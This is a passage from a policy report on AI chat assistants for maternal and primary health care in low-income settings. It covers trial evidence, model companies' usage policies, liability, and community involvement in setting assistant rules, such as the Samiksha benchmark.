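| Content of postnatal care | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | Mothers who had a physical examination: 61% v. 54% |
| Seeking care for danger signs | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) | Mothers who sought care for a danger sign after birth: 16% v. 14% |

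The effects are small, but Jacaranda puts the cost at only 74 US cents per woman for her whole time on the service. The effects are averages over everyone staff could invite, including the roughly 15% who reported receiving no messages. They were probably about a third larger for women who joined.

The last row is the most relevant to escalation, and it shows no significant effect. The service may still have had one, since the interval reaches 0.08, which is as large as the effect on knowledge. But improving care for danger signs was one of the service's stated aims, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was very small.

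The figures in the table are adjusted for differences between the women and between the facilities. Without that adjustment, the effects are about the same size, but only those on knowledge and newborn care are statistically significant. The women also reported their own behaviour and knew whether they were getting the messages, so some may have given answers they had learned from the messages.

During the trial, PROMPTS used much less AI than many services do now. Software identified the topic and priority of each question, then sent automated guidance in about 86% of cases and passed the rest to staff. The last interviews were in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Women also received appointment reminders and 10 to 40 scheduled messages a month during pregnancy, and the trial can't separate their effect from that of the helpdesk. It therefore supports the whole package of text messages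 and nurses, but is weak evidence about replies written by a language model.

The participants also differed from the users deployers worry about most. About 95% could read English or Swahili without difficulty, 65% had finished secondary school, and they lived an average of 24 minutes from the health facility. The service had no audio for women who couldn't read.

### Trials of newer systems

MATRI's pilot did test generated replies. From late February 2026, the platform randomly assigned new users to MATRI or the older intent-matching assistant. Over 14 days, the 14,961 women in the MATRI group sent an average of 1.14 substantive messages each, compared with 0.73 for the 15,038 women using the older assistant, a ratio of 1.57.

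Only 21.4% of women in the MATRI group and 20.2% in the other group sent a substantive message. Among those who did, MATRI's users averaged 5.3 messages and the others 3.6, so most of the difference in use came from how many messages these women sent.

More messages could mean that women found the answers helpful and asked further questions, or that the first answer was unclear and they had to rephrase. About a third of the messages in each group mentioned a specific symptom or condition, so MATRI received more of these in total, which is good only if it answers them safely. The pilot measured engagement, and Jha and colleagues state that this doesn't establish better knowledge, behaviour or health.

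A related study should come closer to showing whether the assistants help. The protocol for *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India* describes a chatbot from Nivi, which operates the same platform. The researchers plan to measure whether women have at least four antenatal visits and timely postnatal care.

Two other randomised trials have tested language models in health care. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports on 2,113 people in urban and rural China, some of whom took a chatbot's e-learning lessons before a consultation. Those who did scored 2.95 on a measure of health awareness, compared with 2.34 for those who had only the consultation. The difference is fairly large, about half a standard deviation, but it is a difference in awareness, and the lessons may have contributed as much as the chatbot.

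The other trial did measure patient outcomes, although the AI advised clinicians rather than patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic contributing 585 patients to the comparison group and 90 to the AI group.

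Clinicians with AI wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. A trial that had measured only the notes would have looked like a clear success. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716. As in the Oxford experiment, good advice often did not change what people did.

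The Nigerian hotline trial is closest to the conditions of a rural health line because the hotline works by voice on a basic phone. PATH and Viamo began enrolling patients in June 2025 and planned to continue until 100 health workers had used the hotline in about 3,000 patient encounters. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), a summary of the study, lists fewer unnecessary referrals among the hoped-for benefits. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

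The hotline study that PATH describes should eventually give a good estimate of how often the hotline's advice is dangerous, since medical experts review the transcripts on the same day. If the experts found no dangerous reply in 3,000 encounters, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. But PATH describes no comparison group, so the study may not show what the workers would have decided alone. If a reply was unsafe, the experts also phone the worker, who then tries to reach the patient. This is the right thing to do, but patients in the study may fare better as a result than patients of a hotline without such a team.

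### How large a trial must be

None of these trials shows that assistants that write their own replies make patients healthier, partly because serious harm is rare. In Assam, about 195 women die for every 100,000 live births. A trial would need about 180,000 births in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend their trial.

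Trials of particular rules can be much smaller. Suppose half of the women who receive a same-day reply go to a clinic, and a new wording might raise this to 60%. Just under 400 women in each group would suffice to detect the difference, and a platform that can already assign users at random, as MATRI's does, could recruit them quickly. Staff would phone each woman a few days later to ask whether she went and what the clinic found. Clinicians must consider both wordings safe, and every group should receive an emergency instruction.

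The table matches each behaviour to a measure and a test. Where it lists more than one test, the cheaper one comes first.

| Behaviour | What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding speech | Errors in symptoms, drug names, numbers and "not" | Labelled recordings in each language |
| Asking for missing facts | Incomplete messages that get the deciding question; complete messages that get a needless one | Labelled cases, then clinician review |
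| Refusing | Dangerous requests answered; safe questions refused; refusals without a usable next step | Labelled cases in polite and crude wording, then clinician review |
| Recognising urgency | Recall and precision at each level of urgency | Labelled cases, then a random sample of live messages that includes unflagged ones |
| Keeping the urgency when the user objects | Conversations that end at the right level, whether the objection was right or wrong | Simulated users, then live transcripts read with the routing logs |
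| Saying that it does not know | Unsupported claims; needless "I don't know" replies; replies that give the wrong reason | An LLM judge tested on paired replies, then clinician review |
| Wording replies clearly | Users who can say correctly what they would do next | Interviews with users who read little, in each language |
| Earning calibrated trust | Share of correct advice followed minus share of incorrect advice followed | An experiment with planted errors, which staff correct before anyone leaves |
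| Disclosing that it is a machine | Users who know what is answering and whether anyone will come | Interviews before launch and again in use |
| Protecting privacy on a shared phone | Earlier questions that the assistant reveals to a second person | Staff who play a relative on a test account |
| Getting people to care | People with a confirmed urgent problem who reached care in time; journeys that proved unnecessary | Follow-up calls, then a randomised trial |

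## Who should set the specification?

A test can show whether an assistant follows its rules, but not whether those rules are right. MATRI's experts and Noora's gave different grades to the case of a baby that moves less than usual, and each assistant could get full marks on its own experts' test. The deployer currently chooses most of the rules, within limits set by model companies and national law.

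### Who decides now

Companies that train models publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy limits what a deployer may build with the model, and a deployer that breaks it can lose access. A behaviour document describes how the model should respond.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the stricter policy on health. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It covers any recommendation that diagnoses a condition, starts or changes a treatment, or interprets a person's symptoms to triage them. A qualified person must review the recommendation, and be free to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. General health information is exempt, as is applying a fixed rule when the model makes no judgement about the individual.

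Under this policy, an assistant can explain the danger signs of pregnancy to anyone. But if a woman writes that her head hurts and asks what to do, a nurse probably has to approve the reply first. A template triggered by a word pattern, like MATRI's for heavy bleeding, would probably count as a fixed rule, but MATRI's second check relies on the model's own label and would not. CataractBot's practice of answering at once and having a doctor check later would also break the rule. (Both systems ran on other companies' models, so the policy doesn't apply to them.)

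Few large services could review every such reply. About a third of the messages in MATRI's pilot mentioned a symptom or condition. If the same share of the 15,000 questions PROMPTS gets each day did, nurses would have 5,000 replies to approve. At one minute each, this would take 83 hours, or more than ten full shifts, and a woman with an emergency might be waiting in the queue. A deployer using Claude could keep emergencies out of the queue by handling danger signs with fixed rules and templates, sending other questions about symptoms to nurses, and letting the model answer general questions without review.

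OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, leave more to the deployer. They forbid tools that give "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". They don't define that phrase, so a deployer could argue that doctors need only approve the documents and check a sample of replies. Whether advice requires a licence also depends on the country. OpenAI may grant exceptions to individual partners, and a large charity can probably negotiate one more easily than a small charity can. A deployer that runs an open model on its own servers falls outside both companies' policies, though the model's licence may set conditions.

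The behaviour documents matter most when a deployer's instructions are harmful or don't cover a situation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lets a deployer restrict the subjects Claude covers and give it a persona. Whatever the deployer's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic's usage policy also requires public chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. Dimagi's instruction never to mention being an AI language model would therefore be risky on Claude, and the deployer would have to make the disclosure some other way. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, so a deployer still needs its own router and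 tests.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults that deployers or users can change (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Judging by the list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, deployers could change the February 2025 version's rule about giving information without regulated advice. In one of the rule's examples, which phosseini describes in a blog post, a user feels dizzy, and the model should mention possible causes such as dehydration or low blood pressure and recommend a health professional. That recommendation doesn't help a woman who has just said she can't reach one, so her deployer has to write a better instruction.

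Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve it. The company also asked roughly 1,000 people to review proposed rules, but it acknowledged in February 2025 that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The document keeps changing, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce an August revision with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

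#### WHO and national governments

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) is guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with images and sound as well as text. It gives governments the primary responsibility for setting standards, according to a summary by the UN Innovation Network. A list that WHO (2026) seems to have written for its own use of AI allows a virtual assistant to give health information to the public, but not medical advice that health professionals haven't verified.

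Anthropic, OpenAI and WHO all separate general information from advice to one person. This separation works for people who can take a personal question to a doctor. But users of a rural health line often ask about their own symptoms, and some ask because they have nobody else to ask.

India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines date from 2020, before today's assistants. They don't allow AI platforms to counsel patients or prescribe medicines, though AI may support a registered doctor who gives the final advice. They leave it unclear whether a charity's WhatsApp line is "counselling" a woman when it tells her to have her blood pressure checked.

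Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 and Rwanda's personal data law of 2021 cover automated decisions in general. Both give people the right not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine makes alone, with exceptions such as consent. A deployer that relies on consent needs to let people who can't read give it, for example by playing a recorded explanation and asking for a spoken yes. Both laws predate assistants that write their own replies, so a deployer should ask a local lawyer what has changed since.

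None of these documents specifies how likely an emergency must be before the assistant sends someone on a two-hour journey, how quickly a nurse must respond, or which Hausa phrase listeners will understand as a warning, so the deployer has to decide these things.

### Who is liable for harm

Model companies' terms place much of the responsibility on others. Anthropic's policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the advice. Askell and colleagues state that deployers take on responsibility for appropriate use when they accept the policy. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) interprets OpenAI's wording on professional advice as part of an effort to protect the company from liability.

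These terms bind the company and the deployer, but a patient who has never seen them has not agreed to them. Her country's law on negligence, medical practice and consumer protection determines what she can claim. A court would also have to work out what went wrong, which is hard when a model, a prompt, a router, an approved document and a nurse may all have contributed. Without logs of what the router did, the court could make the wrong party pay.

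Few of these users could afford to sue. A deployer can name one senior person who is responsible for the specification, take complaints by voice, and buy insurance that compensates patients without making them prove fault. It should not pass the liability to individual nurses, some of whom already avoid answering because they fear blame.

### The candidates

Model developers have the widest reach. If a developer trains its model never to deny being a machine, every small charity that uses the model gets that protection without writing its own rule. Developers also control more and more of the medical content. OpenAI now offers deployers healthcare versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). What goes into such an index affects which country's guidelines the assistant follows. WHO has warned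 that a model asked to guide a poor country's health ministry might reproduce an approach that suits only rich countries, according to the medical news site AuntMinnie.

Deployers know what their users ask and which clinics are open, and they can correct a router the same day they find a fault. But a deployer that writes both the rules and the test is judging its own work, and its funders usually have more power over it than its users do.

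Clinicians know which symptoms are dangerous and can lose their licences for bad advice. Health ministries have a public mandate, and their guidance already supplies much of what MATRI and ASHABot tell users. Of the candidates, only regulators can compel a deployer to act. WHO can compare evidence from many countries and give small ministries a starting point.

Civil-society groups hear from people officials rarely consult, and can raise subjects that an individual woman could not safely raise in public. Users live with the consequences when a rule is wrong, and they know best what they lose when a journey is wasted, who else reads their phone and which words frighten them.

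The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| | Expertise | Accountability to patients | Legitimacy | Keeping rules current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Models, but not local care | Weak, because their contract is with the deployer | Weak | Fast |
| Deployers | Users' questions and local services | Mixed | Mixed | Fast |
| Clinicians | Danger signs and treatment | Strong for their own advice | Strong on clinical facts only | Mixed, because patients come first |
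| Ministries and regulators | National guidelines, but often not AI | Through courts and elections | Strong where people can vote governments out | Slow |
| WHO | Evidence from many countries | Indirect, through governments | Broad but distant | Slow |
| Civil-society groups | Stigma and access to care | Varies, as users rarely choose them | Good if independent of the deployer | Limited by money |
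| Users | Costs, privacy and wording | They live with the results | Strongest on their own lives | Good if somebody pays them to meet |

### Samiksha: a test that communities helped to write

Samiksha ("careful analysis") is an attempt to let Indian communities decide what makes a good chatbot reply. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes its pilot, which ran from June to August 2025. The partners were Microsoft Research India, the data-work organisation Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public involvement in AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* contrasts this approach with the usual one, in which AI researchers define good performance and then test for it.

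The researchers first interviewed one representative each from ARMMAN, Eka Care, iLab, KHPT and Khushi Baby. They came away with a list of health topics and advice on what a good reply looks like. Karya then paid 15 people, five speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, to write questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.

They wrote 810 questions, and many concerned families as much as medicine. One woman had given birth by caesarean six years earlier, and everybody was telling her it was time for another child. She wanted a vaginal birth and asked about the difficulties. Another question was about older women at home who advise breastfeeding immediately after birth, which the hospital's doctors prevent. The older women are usually right about this, so an assistant required to always side with the hospital against the family would give bad advice.

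Three models (Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) answered the questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. For each criterion, they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recorded a spoken explanation. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the better one. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M then served as LLM judges, making the same ratings and comparisons.

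#### Where people and LLM judges disagreed

The human and model judges all ranked Llama last. People ranked Qwen3 first in all three languages, but GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. As a judge, Sarvam-M chose Qwen3's answers most often rather than its own. A deployer who relied on GPT-4o would have picked a model that users liked less than Qwen3.

The two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, gave most answers close to full marks, while people gave lower and much more varied ratings. The correlation between people's scores and either LLM judge's was about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between the two LLM judges' scores was about 0.40. On helpfulness, people's ratings had almost no correlation with Sarvam-M's (0.02) and little with GPT-4o's (0.09).

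Hamna and colleagues report that people marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and weak language that the LLM judges tended to overlook. They conclude that LLM judges can't replace people here but could do a first ranking while people check the riskiest decisions.

The evidence supports this for helpfulness and wording. It is weaker on medical accuracy, which the raters found hard to judge, and the researchers had no expert answers to compare with. The low correlations also exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same score can't correlate strongly with anyone, and differences in strictness between raters lower the correlations further. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer judge might do better.

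#### Whose views it captured

Of the 15 people who wrote questions, 14 had university-level education. All were 19 to 36 years old and used chatbots regularly. The group included no one like a grandmother who can't read and borrows her son's phone. Four of the five civil-society groups had launched chatbots of their own, so the interviews mostly drew on deployers' experience, which is valuable but doesn't provide an independent check on them.

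The groups wanted replies to start by asking for missing details and to take account of the user's family, but neither became a separate scoring criterion. The test also allowed only one reply per question, so an assistant that asked the woman with the headache about her sight could have lost marks for not answering.

The questions that workers invented also tended to be less urgent than real ones. They followed the examples workers had seen, and an example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. Workers adapted 260 real questions from a working chatbot's logs into each language, but the researchers left these out of the scoring because many made little sense without the rest of the conversation.

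Samiksha has since grown. *UPDESH* (2025) repeats its method with 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages on health, education, finance and law, and Karya reports collecting more than 20,000 questions. The additions will help deployers who serve speakers of those languages, but unless the project recruits people who can't read, it won't learn what they want.

### How people who do not read can take part

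Samiksha's raters could have done their work without reading. They already explained their scores aloud, and staff could have read the questions and answers to them, as Raghunath and colleagues did with chats in Bangalore.

Choosing between two replies is easier than setting a rule. STELA, an American project that Hamna and colleagues cite, comes closer to rule-setting because it held focus groups in which underrepresented communities discussed how chatbots should behave.

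Experience outside AI suggests that people with little schooling can also handle difficult public choices. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) describes two meetings of randomly selected residents in rural Uganda, where literacy was low. Participants discussed local policies in small moderated groups. Many changed their opinions and could give reasons, and the researchers found no sign that better-off participants had dominated.

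Discussion can also improve health. Tripathy, Nair and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of women's groups in Jharkhand and Odisha, where many women could not read. A local facilitator used stories and picture cards to help each group choose its most important problems around birth and plan what to do about them. Over three years, newborn mortality was 32% lower in areas with groups than in areas without. The women were planning their own action rather than writing rules for a machine, but they were weighing the same dangers.

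Ordinary public meetings are less promising. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2019) analysed transcripts of village assemblies in South India. Women were less likely than men to speak, to set the agenda or to get a relevant response from officials. Reserving the village presidency for a woman did not make women speak more, but it made officials more likely to respond to them.

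A deployer could combine these lessons in an afternoon. A woman from the area would play a group three recorded replies to one question, such as the one about ginger juice and abortion. She would ask what each listener would do next, and whether any reply would cause trouble if a relative heard it. After the discussion, each woman would drop a token into one of three covered pots, so nobody could see her choice. The results would show which wording to use, and the discussion might reveal a danger that no clinician had considered.

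### A division of labour

No candidate in the earlier table is strong in every column, so it makes sense to divide responsibility for the specification. The table below assigns each rule to whoever knows most about it and can be held accountable for it.

| Who decides | Rules |
|---|---|
| A common floor for every country | Disclose that the assistant is a machine. Direct people in danger to care. Say what it can't answer. Never invent a dose. Never lower the urgency because of persuasion alone. Never reveal earlier questions. |
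| National clinical authority | Danger signs, with the week of pregnancy and the hours a woman can wait. Approved doses. The kind of facility that can treat each problem. Age limits and reporting duties under national law. |
| Community | Words for symptoms. The assistant's name and voice. The order of options. What may appear on a shared screen. How heavily a wasted journey should count. |
| Deployer | Routers, prompts and phone numbers. Night cover. Tests in each language after every change. |

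WHO could write the common minimum specification, and developers could train their models to follow it. Deployers that use open models would have to check that the model follows it and add what is missing. The specification needs testing in every language, and companies have begun to agree to this. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, report that voluntary commitments launched at a summit in New Delhi in February include multilingual evaluation.

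This division is hard to apply to the threshold for urgency, which depends on both facts and values. Clinicians can estimate how likely an emergency is, but they can't say how bad it is for a particular woman to lose a day's pay. Suppose the ministry rules that, for a certain symptom, an assistant must advise going to a clinic the same day if the chance of danger is 5% or more. Women in a town with a clinic nearby might prefer to get this advice at 2%, and the deployer could lower the threshold for them. Women in a remote village might say they would travel only at 10%. The assistant should still give them the advice at 5%, and explain how large the danger is so that each woman can decide whether to go.

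This arrangement gives the ministry a lot of power, and the number it sets could be wrong. The ministry should publish its reasons and review them once deployers have data on how often women who got the advice turned out to be in danger. If a deployer finds that the national guidelines omit a danger sign or define one too narrowly, it should be able to use a more cautious rule at once and report the problem, instead of waiting for the next edition.

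A law that bans a subject causes a harder conflict. Anthropic tells deployers to follow local law where it conflicts with the company's high-risk requirements, and a charity that broke the law might have to close. If a government banned contraceptive advice to unmarried women, a common floor couldn't make up for the ban, but it could require the assistant to say that there are questions it can't answer, so that a user doesn't mistake a partial reply for a full one. The assistant should also still direct her to care in an emergency.

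### Majority norms and unpaid work

Giving communities a say could harm the people who most need a private source of advice. If 90 of 100 households want the assistant to tell unmarried girls nothing about contraception, following their wishes would harm girls in all 100, and few of those girls could object in front of their parents. Deployers could address this by letting communities change the wording of a reply but not its substance, so that no community could remove an option in the national guidelines.

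The clinicians who check that new wording keeps the facts intact may share the majority's embarrassment. Young women, women from minority groups and others who might lose information should therefore meet separately and review each change before launch. A deployer should treat one credible account of harm as a reason to stop and reconsider a change, even if most participants like it.

Communities also disagree among themselves, as the groups in Samiksha did. One group favoured a reassuring, even slightly optimistic, reply that directs the user to care. Another wanted complete facts with references. The groups also reported that health workers such as ASHAs preferred short answers, while patients and caregivers preferred longer, more comforting ones. Averaging these views would please nobody, so the assistant can keep the facts the same and vary the length and tone with the user, as long as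 reassurance never makes an illness sound milder than it is.

The other objection concerns who does the work. Samiksha did not pay the civil-society groups, which had time for a few hour-long sessions but not for writing or grading answers. Karya paid the workers 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each evaluation. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay the groups as the project grows. Without payment, the groups with the most staff and the best English will have the most influence, and extra work can easily go undone, as it did with ASHABot's unpaid nurse-midwives.

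Paying users need not be expensive. If a day's wage is 400 rupees, paying 30 women to meet for four days a year would cost 48,000 rupees, plus travel and childcare. But women may hesitate to criticise an organisation that pays them and answers their health questions. Samiksha's workers gave more critical feedback once they understood that they were the evaluators and that nobody was evaluating them. An outside facilitator could explain this at the start. At the next meeting, the deployer could tell the women which of their suggested changes it had made and why it had rejected the others.
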